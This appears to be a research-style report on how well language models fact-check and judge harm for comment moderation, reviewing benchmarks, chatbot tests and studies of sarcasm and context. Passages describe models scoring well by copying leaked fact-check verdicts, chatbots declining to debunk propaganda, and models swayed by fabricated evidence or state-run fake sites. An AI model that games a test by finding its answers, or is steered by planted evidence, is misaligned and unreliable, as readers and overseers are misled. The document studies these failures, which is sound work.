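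The rating scale accounts for part of this. Moderators rarely need to distinguish half-true claims from mostly false ones. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right after researchers merged the ratings into true and false. GPT-5.4 mini's macro-F1 of 0.70 was also for only two classes.

DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models improved greatly with web search, while the Gemini models did slightly worse. The overall gain, which they describe as moderate, averages these opposite results. The Gemini models rarely linked to a source, so they probably made little use of search.

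### What the database contained

Models given the database could score well by copying PolitiFact's verdicts, and even GPT-4o mini reached 0.89. Each of the 24,451 summaries in the database ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. For every claim, the software fetched the summaries closest to it in meaning, and the summary of the article about that very claim was among the top six 98% of the time, usually in first place. The model only had to identify that summary and repeat its rating.

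DeVerna and colleagues' test establishes that models from 2024 could reliably match a claim to an existing fact-check in a large collection. The researchers searched with PolitiFact's own wording of each claim, however, so the models would probably score lower on comments, which people write in their own words. DeVerna and colleagues also conclude that the models' main limit is access to the right information, and that the models reason well enough once they have it. The test can't establish that the models reason well enough, since copying a fact-check's rating takes very little reasoning.

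Web search gave the GPT models a similar shortcut. GPT-4o's search version linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers, and both GPT search models cited fact-checking sites more than any other kind of source. So the score of 0.76 also comes partly from finding the answers the researchers used for marking.

Later tests try to stop models from finding the published answer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) takes evidence only from an approved list of sites and leaves out two fact-checking sites to reduce this kind of leak. It also sets a date for every claim, because "Alice is the CEO of Company X" can be true in one month and false in the next. The test environment in *OpenFC* (2026) removes pages that appeared after a cutoff date and pages whose date it can't establish.

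Old test sets can also leak into training data. The fact-checking company Lenz points out that AVeriTeC, a standard set of real claims with human verdicts, has been public since 2023, so current models have probably seen the answers. Using newer claims doesn't fully solve this. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examines four claims from fact-checks of late 2025. Six models whose training had ended before then still wrote articles about these claims that closely resembled the fact-checkers' own. According to the paper, the claims were new but concerned facts that were already public, such as historical events and established policies. They are therefore a poor test of how models handle news, but the result is encouraging for moderation because it means a model can refute some new claims with what it already knows.

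### How often fact-checkers agree with one another

These tests use professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers, but fact-checkers often disagree with one another, and a study of X shows how much this disagreement matters.

Users of X can tag Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, or Perplexity, an AI search service, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected such requests made in English between February and September 2025 and compared a sample of the verdicts with those of human fact-checkers. Their figures have changed as they revised the paper. An early version had almost 1.4 million requests, according to Indicator's article *Grok is this true?* (January 2026). The newest version, from September 2026, has two more authors, Lin and Pennycook, and a new title, *Fact-checking using AI*. The figures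 below are from that version, as reported in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026).

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,671,841 | 1,555,275 |
| Posts that fact-checkers rated | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |

In February the researchers reported that Grok agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. In the newer figures the gap is 1.4 percentage points, which on 188 posts could easily be chance. The two results may differ partly because they are for different versions of Grok. The February figure is for the bot's replies on X, and the researchers noted then that versions of Grok reached through its programming interface did better. The newer figure is for Grok-3.

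An accuracy of 58% is close to the roughly 59% that a professional fact-checker would score on the same measure, but a system could score higher. Suppose that all three fact-checkers rated every post. Their average agreement would be 59.3% if they were unanimous on about 39% of the posts and split two to one on the rest. A system that always gave the majority's verdict would match a randomly chosen fact-checker every time on the unanimous posts and two times in three on the others, or about 80% of the time overall. That is the highest score possible under these assumptions, and the limit would be lower if all three gave different verdicts on some posts. A reported score of 95% on posts like these would therefore be a reason to suspect that the system had access to the answers.

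Similar agreement rates don't mean similar errors, since a disagreement between "true" and "mostly true" is less serious than one between "true" and "false". The February version reports how serious disagreements were only for the two bots. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had judged, opposite ratings to 13.6%, and ratings that differed less sharply to the remaining third. Wack and Warren found a similar pattern in a later sample of Grok's answers, from early 2026. They asked a Perplexity model to judge the same posts, and where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. It rated 60% of the posts that Grok had called mixed as accurate. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since both models may rely on the same web pages.

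Tests that rely mainly on fact-checkers' claims also show little about whether a model can recognise a true claim, because fact-checkers rate few claims true. Wack and Warren counted 115,952 verdicts by 39 fact-checking organisations and found that only 8% were "true", while Grok gave that verdict to about half of the posts on which it reached a clear answer. On a live platform, a model needs to recognise true claims to avoid accusing people who are right.

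### Do people believe the verdicts?

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Reading a model's fact-check made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have done in other studies. When the researchers told participants which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. These results come from the February version.

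An earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), was less encouraging. It found that a model's fact-checks could make readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the model identified 90% of the false headlines. The harm occurred when the model was wrong or unsure. Readers became less likely to believe true headlines that it had called false. The two experiments are compatible if people tend to move towards whatever verdict they read, in which case the benefit depends on how often the model is right.

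### Claims that are too new

DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, which is when moderators most need help. Mirac Suzgun and James Zou describe a test that comes closer in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026). On each of 14 days in February 2026, they wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reports by six regional BBC services and asked six commercial chatbots to answer them. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Accuracy was 16 to 17% lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

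Suzgun and Zou used three language models to sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had not found anything sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a related source with different facts and answered from that. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. This is much stronger evidence that finding the source is the bottleneck than the PolitiFact test was, because these articles did not include a verdict.

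The problem was worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% in the other five services. The chatbots read Hindi well, but they tended to find English pages instead of the Hindi article. For example, the BBC's Hindi report put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one model answered 10%, a figure it took from an English industry site.

A reliable article already existed for these questions, but a rumour often spreads before anyone has reported on it. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking GPT-5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini about claims just before it published its own checks. Over five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Roughly four in five of the errors made before publication concerned a picture or video. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated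 image of a window on a Ryanair flight as real, and all of them corrected this after Full Fact's article appeared. In other cases, a model cited the article when it changed its answer, and in a few it repeated the error even though the article was available.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had reached the models through a programming interface and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google objected that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and said that its website debunked the same claims when the company tried them. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of those claims were already online, so its result doesn't show what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

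Grok has made the same kind of error about war news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), a study of about 130,000 posts, found Grok's answers on breaking news inaccurate and contradictory. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), which covers the larger war that began in February 2026, found that Grok missed some manipulated images but was accurate in other cases where it cited fact-checkers.

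A fact can also be too new for a model when it replaces an older answer. Later in 2026, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* tested leading chatbots on the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the main false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave superseded rules or figures as current, and several described rules that hold in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A moderation system that relied on outdated information would flag a commenter who knew about the change.

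### When the evidence is false

Retrieval helps only if the retrieved documents are accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The researchers wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions in July 2026.

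On average, the AI tools debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also failed outright less often than search engines, which were counted as failing when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed. Morgan Wack, one of the researchers behind the Grok comparison above, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

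People who spread false stories can create that situation on purpose. NewsGuard reports that Microsoft's Copilot, when asked how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, cited an English-language site from a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly run by the Chinese government. Models can also fail by refusing to answer. Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A model that refuses may still have the answer and the evidence for it.

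Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, measured how convincing false evidence affects a model's judgement. Their benchmark, MISBELIEF, contains 4,800 false claims, each with made-up supporting evidence that would be hard to disprove. Seven models, including GPT-5, rated their belief in each claim on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally rejected the claims when shown no evidence, but their belief scores rose by 93% on average when the evidence was included. On the subtlest falsehoods, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

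The models could not look beyond the documents they were given, and experts judged 89.5% of that evidence credible. A careful person who could read only those documents might also have come to believe the claims. The result matters most for systems that judge a comment from a few retrieved pages without checking who wrote them. Wan and colleagues found that a warning from another model, which had looked for signs that the evidence was meant to deceive, consistently reduced the effect.

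### Lack of evidence or lack of ability?

Many of these errors would disappear if the right document were easier to find. These are most of the wrong answers in the BBC test, including those in Hindi, and the errors about false claims that chatbots rejected as soon as Full Fact published a check. A stronger model would still need the documents. A publisher can help by giving its system access to local records, official statistics and sources in its readers' language.

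Models also make errors when the evidence is available. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines why they fail to use it, with questions whose answers changed after the models were trained. In the controlled part of the test, seven model set-ups, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, received the same ten search results for each question. One of the paper's measures is how often models answer from the short extracts on the results page without opening any of the pages.

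Models also do worse when a question contains a false premise. Suzgun and Zou rewrote some of their BBC questions so that each contained one false detail. The four strongest models they tried had answered 88 to 96% of the original questions correctly. On the altered ones, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, so it often noticed the falsehood and still got the answer wrong. The BBC's reports were as easy to find as before, so a lack of evidence can't explain the drop. Comments often contain such premises. Someone who writes about "the jab that put 40 people in the county hospital" is assuming the claim that needs checking. Half of the questions in NPR's experiment also contained a false premise, and the chatbots there seem to have done better, but the stories were widely known and NewsGuard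 had already checked them.

Models are also bad at declining to answer when they lack evidence. In the PolitiFact test, the software failed to fetch the right article for about 3% of the claims. The prompt told the models to answer "not enough information" when the summaries were irrelevant, but they often gave a rating anyway, and they sometimes declined when the right article was there. Full Fact's pictures may show the same weakness. If OpenAI is right that the models received only a link, some of them called the image real instead of replying that they couldn't see it.

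Chatbots sometimes misjudge a claim only because they haven't examined the available evidence thoroughly enough. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. If a second attempt succeeds by searching the same web, the evidence was already available during the first.

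### Caulfield's overnight agent

Caulfield has built a system around this idea and argues that it has already overtaken human fact-checkers. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, a post from 23 November, Caulfield (2026) reports that he gave an AI agent 82 new photos from X and let it work overnight without supervision. He calls the results "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do".

His examples are impressive. One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying a video game in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox edition would not reach North American shops until June 2005. Another photo showed the wrestler and actor John Cena in a red dress. The agent found the original,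 taken on a film set in 2023, in which he wore different clothes, and matched the two backgrounds.

Full Fact's chatbots did worst on this kind of task. The comparison isn't exact, but Caulfield's agent examined the photos themselves, looked for earlier copies and could spend far longer on each one than a chatbot spends on a reply. His results suggest that many of the chatbots' failures with pictures came from quick answers and poor access to the image, rather than from a lasting limit on what models can do.

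The post is weaker as a measurement. Caulfield judged his own system, didn't have other fact-checkers work on the same photos, and doesn't say how many of the 82 checks contained mistakes. He says the results need human validation. Many of the checks also relied on older fact-checks, because the photo was a variation on something already debunked. Caulfield regards this as normal, since much human fact-checking also consists of finding earlier work. But even a strong agent therefore benefits from the organisations whose work he expects it to transform. He predicts that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a process that AI mostly carries out.

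An agent that needs a night for 82 photos is too slow to check every comment on a large platform, but one careful verdict on a claim can be reused for thousands of comments, which a cheaper model can sort by their stance on the claim. Claims that left no record are harder to check. Caulfield's agent could use a dated interview, a product announcement and a press photograph, but there may be nothing comparable for a purely local rumour. In that case, the correct verdict is that the claim is undecidable.

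## Can language models judge how much harm a claim could do?

Moderators sometimes have to act on a comment before anyone knows whether it is true, and they can safely ignore many comments that are plainly false. Both decisions depend on how much harm the claim could do. Language models judge harm less reliably than they judge whether a post contains misinformation. On yes-or-no questions about harm, the models tested agree with people about 70 to 75% of the time. On a three-level scale, the best result so far is no better than always giving the same answer.

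### Two comments about a flood

Suppose a river is rising and the council has told one neighbourhood to leave by nightfall. Under the local newspaper's story, someone writes, "The Romans built that bridge." The bridge dates from 1874, so the claim is false, but believing it won't change what anyone does.

Someone else writes, "Stayed put for the last three floods and so did my whole street. Nobody got hurt." All of this is true, but forecasters expect this flood to rise a metre higher than those did, and a family that treats the comment as advice could drown.

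The second comment is dangerous for several reasons besides the severity of the outcome. It is likely to persuade people, because it is a first-hand account and many residents would rather stay at home anyway. The danger is immediate, so a correction may come too late. Some of its readers have to decide tonight, and acting on it takes no effort. The same comment would be harmless a year later, or to a reader in another country. Its truth would be the same in each case, so a moderator can't judge how urgent it is only from whether the claim is true.

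### How fact-checkers rank claims

Interviews with 23 professional fact-checkers, reported in *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), confirmed that they rely on judgements of harm when choosing what to check. Full Fact, for example, considers whether a topic could make people's lives worse, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). Collections of fact-checks therefore contain few harmless falsehoods like the claim about the bridge, so tests built on them can't show much about whether a model can recognise one.

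Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a scheme based on a comparison of 250 inaccurate or misleading claims, some of which had contributed to real harm while similar ones had not. It has three main questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim misunderstand the situation in a way that matters? A report that names the wrong type of plane in a crash would not have this effect.
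2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm? A damaging boycott needs thousands of believers, but one was enough for the attack on a Washington pizza restaurant that a conspiracy theory had linked to child abuse.
3. Can those people act on the belief, and do they want to?

The flood comment meets all three conditions. Readers would wrongly conclude that the street is safe tonight, someone could die if even one household believed this, and that household would only have to stay where it is. The comment is accurate, but the scheme would treat it as substantively false because it leaves out the context that makes this flood different.

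Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the scheme since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones says it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently, and wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what happens. Until they do, the scheme is useful as a checklist, but its predictions are untested.

### Can falsehood stand in for harm?

If false claims were nearly always the harmful ones, platforms would hardly need to judge harm separately. *DariMis* (Baktash, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) provides data that can test this. Raters with native or near-native Dari, a language of Afghanistan, labelled 9,224 YouTube videos as misinformation, partly true or true, and separately gave each a harm level.

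Low harm meant a video was unlikely to do significant harm even if inaccurate. Medium meant moderate harm if people believed it, as with misleading political commentary or less critical health claims. High meant severe harm, as with fabricated medical guidance, incitement to violence and "institutional destabilisation". The raters agreed about equally well on the type of information and on harm, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.71 and 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

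| | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm | Medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 919 | 786 | 377 | 55.9% |
| Partly true | 4,329 | 1,136 | 70 | 21.8% |
| True | 1,591 | 16 | 0 | 1.0% |

Baktash and colleagues conclude that a classifier for the type of information also works as a filter for harm, but this holds only for the high-harm videos, of which 377 out of 447 (84%) were misinformation. Of the 2,385 videos with medium or high harm, 1,222 were partly true or true, so even a perfect detector of misinformation would miss just over half. The researchers suggest also sending partly true videos to human reviewers. This would catch nearly all the harmful videos, but reviewers would have to look at 83% of the collection.

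The definitions may also make the link look stronger than it is. They give "fabricated medical guidance" as an example of high harm, so raters had little reason to rate a true claim that high.

The models in the study predict the type of information but not the harm level. The best one, ParsBERT, is a small model trained on Persian text. It found 67% of the misinformation using only the title and description. Baktash and colleagues think the most promising next step is to predict both labels together.

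### Accurate stories about vaccine deaths

On Facebook, most of the estimated harm came from stories that a falsehood detector would have let through. In their 2024 *Science* study of vaccine links, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions about 46 times as much as flagged ones. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* contrasts a false post about microchips in the vaccine with an accurate article about a rare event, the death of a young, healthy person after vaccination.

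The unflagged stories were less persuasive per view (MIT Sloan, 2024), so people must have viewed them more than 46 times as often as the flagged ones. ScienceAlert reports that the unflagged stories came largely from credible mainstream outlets and drew hundreds of millions of views.

By these estimates, a classifier that caught all the flagged stories and no others would have addressed about 2% of the harm. A better detector might have addressed more, because fact-checkers may never have looked at some of the false stories. But any detector of falsehood would still have missed the harmful stories that were accurate.

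Platforms shouldn't delete accurate reports of deaths, which are news, but they could add what the headline leaves out, such as how rare these deaths are. The study also shows that harm depends on reach, which a model can't judge from the text of a comment, though the platform can supply the view count.

### Language models as judges of harm

*Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 false claims from Reddit posts about two 2024 hurricanes and the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires. Three trained raters judged, yes or no, whether each claim sounded like something that could really happen in a disaster, and whether people who believed it might act in ways that put them or others at high risk, for example by ignoring an evacuation order. A rumour that floodwater had reached the castle at Disney World was believable but low-risk. A rumour that the $750 payments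 from FEMA, the American disaster agency, were loans could have stopped survivors from applying for help.

The table compares the models' answers with the raters' majority answers for both disasters together.

| Model | Believable: accuracy | Believable: kappa | Harmful: accuracy | Harmful: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, instructions only | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.1, with examples | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
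| Qwen3-32B, instructions only | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B, with examples | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.1 was much better at judging whether people would believe a claim than whether believing it would do harm. All three raters gave the same answer about harm for 82% of the hurricane claims and 76% of the wildfire claims, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap. The raters' criteria for harm may be part of the difficulty. They were told to rate "FEMA is intentionally refusing aid to hurricane victims" as high-risk because it could stop people asking for help, but to rate a claim that President Biden was slow to return a governor's calls as low-risk. Worked examples helped both models, but asking GPT-5.1 to explain its answers did not. Four small fine-tuned classifiers did barely better than chance on harm, although they were trained on only a few hundred claims.

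Rating harm on a finer scale is harder still. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026) had two cancer-care experts label 400 Reddit posts from cancer communities. The experts agreed well on whether a post contained misinformation (kappa 0.85), but much less on whether the risk was low, moderate or high (kappa 0.30). Models also did worse on risk, with a best F1 of about 0.40, compared with 0.90 for finding misinformation, with each class weighted by its size. After a third expert had settled the disagreements, 58% of the misinformation posts were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored about 0.43 on risk.

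The model may also exaggerate risk. The researchers applied their best set-up, which used Gemini 3.0 Flash, to 1,730 posts that two models had classed as misinformation, and it rated only 30% as low-risk. This only suggests exaggeration, because the two sets of posts differ. But a system that overrates risk would fill a review queue with minor errors.

Yao's raters probably agreed with each other more than the cancer experts did because their question was easier. It had two possible answers and came with a list of the consequences that counted. Platforms can write their questions the same way. They will also get better answers if they extract the claim from the comment first. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive health information on social media, found that most models were much worse at finding inaccuracies and harms in a whole video than at checking a single claim they were given.

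Stronger models than these are now available and may do better, but they can't fix a scale on which experts disagree about the right answer. Agreement from a second model isn't a safe check either. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025) found that large models agreed with one another when rating the harmfulness of text written by smaller models, but did not agree with students or experts.

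### What people want platforms to do

Even a reliable harm score would not settle what to do with a comment. Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick (2022), in *Remove, Reduce, Inform*, asked American crowd workers about 368 news articles, many from dubious sources. For each article, 54 raters, divided equally among liberals, conservatives and others, searched for evidence. They then scored how misleading the article was and how much harm would result if people were misinformed about its topic, both from 1 to 7, and chose which actions, if any, they wanted platforms to take.

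A majority wanted a warning label on 104 articles, reduced distribution for 70 and removal for 12. Only one article had more than 70% support for removal. Liberals and conservatives wanted action on similar numbers of articles, but each group wanted more action against sources on the other side. People within each group also disagreed.

The two scores predicted these preferences well. For removal, the researchers' equation is:

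log-odds of wanting removal = −5.26 + 0.73 × misleadingness + 0.24 × harm

A result above zero means that more than half of raters would want the article removed. One extra point of misleadingness counts about three times as much as one extra point of harm. For an article that is not misleading at all (1) on a topic where misinformation would be extremely harmful (7), the equations predict that 56% of people would want it labelled, 43% would want its distribution reduced and 5% would want it removed. Few articles are this extreme, and the study didn't cover comments, but the result suggests that people would accept a warning under the flood comment and object to its deletion.

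The equation misses some things that people care about. A satirical article with an invented quotation from Bill Clinton scored 6.0 for misleadingness and 4.0 for harm. The equation predicts that 51% of raters would want it removed, but only 38% did, perhaps because some recognised the joke.

### Could harm rules suppress lawful opinion?

Critics of harm standards argue that they give platforms a reason to remove lawful but unwelcome opinions. Almost any political view could harm somebody if enough people acted on it, and whoever runs the platform makes the judgement. People from different groups also see different harms. Pessianzadeh and colleagues warn that automated labelling can flag patients' real worries and good-faith questions about treatment.

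A harm test can protect speech when platforms add it to a test of truth. Meta removes misinformation and unverifiable rumours that its expert partners consider "likely to directly contribute to a risk of imminent violence or physical harm". For misinformation, an authoritative third party must also have found the claim false. That condition excludes opinions, which are neither true nor false, and accurate stories, such as a true account of a vaccine death. A rule against falsehood alone would remove far more, including the comment about the Roman bridge. Cunliffe-Jones similarly argues that the three-question scheme can help prevent over-zealous regulation by identifying false claims with no real potential for harm. The scheme also doesn't count a false belief or a passing emotional reaction as harm in itself.

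This reply is convincing for physical dangers but weaker when the list of harms includes loss of trust in institutions, as it does in some form in both DariMis and Yao's guidelines. "They're turning people away at the shelter" could be a false rumour that keeps families from safety, or a true complaint that officials would prefer nobody to read, and nobody may be able to check it in time on the night of a flood. Meta's rule on unverifiable rumours covers such a comment without requiring proof that it is false, so the decision to remove it depends almost entirely on how harmful it is judged to be. Meta leaves that judgement to experts. The models tested often disagreed with people about harm, so a platform that used one here should let it choose which comments the experts see first, not which ones to delete.

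## Which comments do the models misread, and whose are wrongly flagged?

Models tend to misjudge a comment's stance, truth or harm when it means something other than what it literally says, as with sarcasm, quotation and hints. They also flag some people's ordinary speech more often than other people's. Researchers have measured this inequality mainly for insults and slurs, so nobody yet knows how large it is for misinformation.

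### Four older models and a panel of students

In a 2026 University of Bristol study by Wojtczak and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a post contained misinformation 67.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for a panel of 18 student raters. It was the best of the four OpenAI models tested, but these date from November 2023 to August 2024, and current models may do much better.

Neither score is good. The paper describes the sample as 88% misinformation, but the published scores of all four models fit a smaller, more balanced test of 61 posts, 44 of which (72%) contained misinformation. On that test, always answering "misinformation" would give 72.1% accuracy and an F1 of 84%. That F1 is lower than the 94% implied by the described mix, but higher than that of the students (81%) and every model in the main comparison. The table shows the counts that the published scores imply.

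| | Misinformation caught (of 44) | Accurate posts flagged (of 17) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27 | 5 | 63.9% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26 | 6 | 60.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 9 | 62.3% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36 | 12 | 67.2% | 0.56 |
| Always "misinformation" | 44 | 17 | 72.1% | 0.42 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest accuracy of the four largely because it called most posts misinformation, including 12 of the 17 accurate ones. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, had the highest macro-F1, but with only 17 accurate posts the order could easily be due to chance. The students' scores imply that they also flagged most of the accurate posts. The researchers chose these 18 students from a group of 25, partly for their precision on misinformation, so an unselected group would probably have done slightly worse.

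It is also unclear how much the prompt helped. According to the abstract, the 67.2% came from prompts that ask the model to reason step by step, but the paper's comparison of prompts lists 72.1% for that method, which is also the score of the rule that always gives the same answer.

The models did much worse on questions about "perception and intent", which cover sarcasm, irony, implied meaning and the writer's purpose. GPT-4 Turbo matched the panel's answer 23.8% of the time, while individual students matched it about 60% of the time. If most of these questions offered five answers, as the rating scale on the students' form suggests, guessing would score about 20%. The students had an advantage, because each was part of the panel whose answer counted as correct and the researchers had selected them partly for agreeing with the majority, but that can't account for a gap this wide.

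In this study, the models' stated confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy on simple questions about content, where the correlation between the two was 0.72. On questions about intent, the correlation was only 0.33. The models often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so a platform that sent human reviewers only the comments a model was unsure about would miss many of those that most need review.

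### Sarcasm

Suppose someone comments on a story about flu vaccination, "Can't wait for my second head to grow in." The writer is mocking people who fear the vaccine, but a model that takes the words literally will find a false claim about side effects. Sarcasm can also hide a claim. "Amazing luck, the mayor's brother-in-law winning the contract again" is an accusation of corruption, but a model that reads it literally will mistake it for congratulations.

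Wojtczak and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo treated a post satirising health misinformation as genuine. Another post hinted at unproven corruption by a politician. Several students noticed its sarcastic tone and thought it misleading, but the models interpreted it as ordinary political criticism. The researchers chose this second post because every model had done badly on it, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

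Tests of sarcasm also cover few varieties of English. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of adapting models to regional English, evaluates sarcasm detection on BESSTIE, a benchmark of British, Indian and Australian texts. BESSTIE is the only existing dialect benchmark with tasks specific to those three varieties. A model's good score on American sarcasm is therefore weak evidence of how well it will interpret sarcastic comments in British or Indian English.

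### Quoting a claim to refute it

A commenter might write, "'Boiled onions in your socks cure pneumonia.' Please stop sending my nan this stuff." The first sentence is a dangerous false claim on its own, but the commenter is quoting it to object to it, without saying outright that it is false.

Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, for example by quoting a harmful claim to rebut it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) showed that even the recent language models of the time failed to make this distinction. The failure caused errors in detecting misinformation and hate speech, and systems built on the models censored people who were answering harmful content. Prompts that taught the models the distinction reduced the errors. This is a good reason for operators to add such an instruction, which is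 easy to do, though it may do little for newer models that already make the distinction.

Newer models seem to make this error less often. GPT-5.6 confused support with opposition in only 1.4% of Li and colleagues' Chinese messages, though those messages were about ordinary topics. Even at that rate, a platform that sorted a million messages would mislabel about 13,500 of them this way.

### Replies and hints

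"Same thing happened to his sister" is harmless under a post about a lost suitcase, but it adds a second case to the rumour under a comment blaming a vaccine for a boy's seizure. The obvious remedy is to show the model the thread, but two practical problems make this difficult.

One difficulty is working out which message a reply answers. YouTube has only one level of replies, so an answer to a reply appears under the same top-level comment, with at most the other user's name to show whom it answers. Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, in *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse* (2025), had to reconstruct the pairs for a set of comments under BBC News videos. They matched each reply to the latest message by the user it named, or to the message just before it if it named nobody. They paired top-level comments with the video's title instead of the video itself.

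The context may also be missing. Some replies in that collection had lost the message they answered, because its author or YouTube had deleted it. Removing a comment can therefore make its replies harder to moderate. If a platform removes the comment about the seizure and keeps no copy for its own systems, a model can't tell what "Same thing happened to his sister" refers to.

The measured gain from context is sometimes small. *SPOT* (2025) tested models on finding critical interventions in French Facebook conversations, and adding information about each comment's context raised the F1 of the fine-tuned classifiers from 0.75 to 0.78. Critical comments may need context least, because people who object to something usually show it in their own words, as Li and Scarton found with denials of rumours. Comments that support a claim would probably gain more from it.

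*Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) also gives the model context, but of a broader kind. It groups comments from climate discussions by meaning, uses a language model to merge the groups into a few profiles, and supplies a comment's profile along with its text when predicting which type of misinformation it contains. It does this on the theory that people's habits of argument recur across threads and carry information that a single comment lacks. But an accurate comment about the cost of wind farms could be wrongly flagged if it makes the point the way climate sceptics usually do. The profiles belong to comments and not to users, so at least a person's past comments don't determine how a model classifies the next one.

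Context does not help if the writer only implies the claim. For example, "Funny how nobody on that ward was ill until the nurses came round with the needles" contains no statement that a search could refute. Two of the Bristol case studies are similar. One post promoted raw vegetable juice for serious illness, and the models treated it as a personal story. The other passed on a doubtful claim about pregnancy as an expression of surprise, and the models treated it as curiosity. The students flagged both, mostly because they thought about what a reader might do next.

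*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested open and commercial language models as moderators and found that they had limited ability to detect subtle hate speech and implicit bias about gender and race.

### Opinion taken for fact

A system that rewrites comments as claims before checking them can wrongly flag opinions as false. "This council has never cared about our side of the river" is an opinion, unlike "This council has cut our side's road budget every year since 2019", which could be checked against the council's accounts. The system might rewrite the opinion as "The council neglects the east side", search for evidence, find an official page about a new playground and call the comment false.

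The European Journalism Observatory's *Testing Large Language Models (LLMs) for disinformation analysis* reports on several models that labelled disinformation-related posts in eight languages, using instructions alone. It gives the example of the post "The vaccine was rushed. No one knows what's really in it", for which a well-prompted model might name health authorities as the target, "experimental vaccines" as the narrative, and distrust and fear as the emotions. These labels are reasonable for studying posts that researchers already know to be related to disinformation. In a live comment section, they would risk wrongly flagging the many people who think that governments hurried but have no further theory about it. The post's second sentence is false if meant literally, because manufacturers publish the ingredients, but many people who write such a sentence only mean that they are uneasy.

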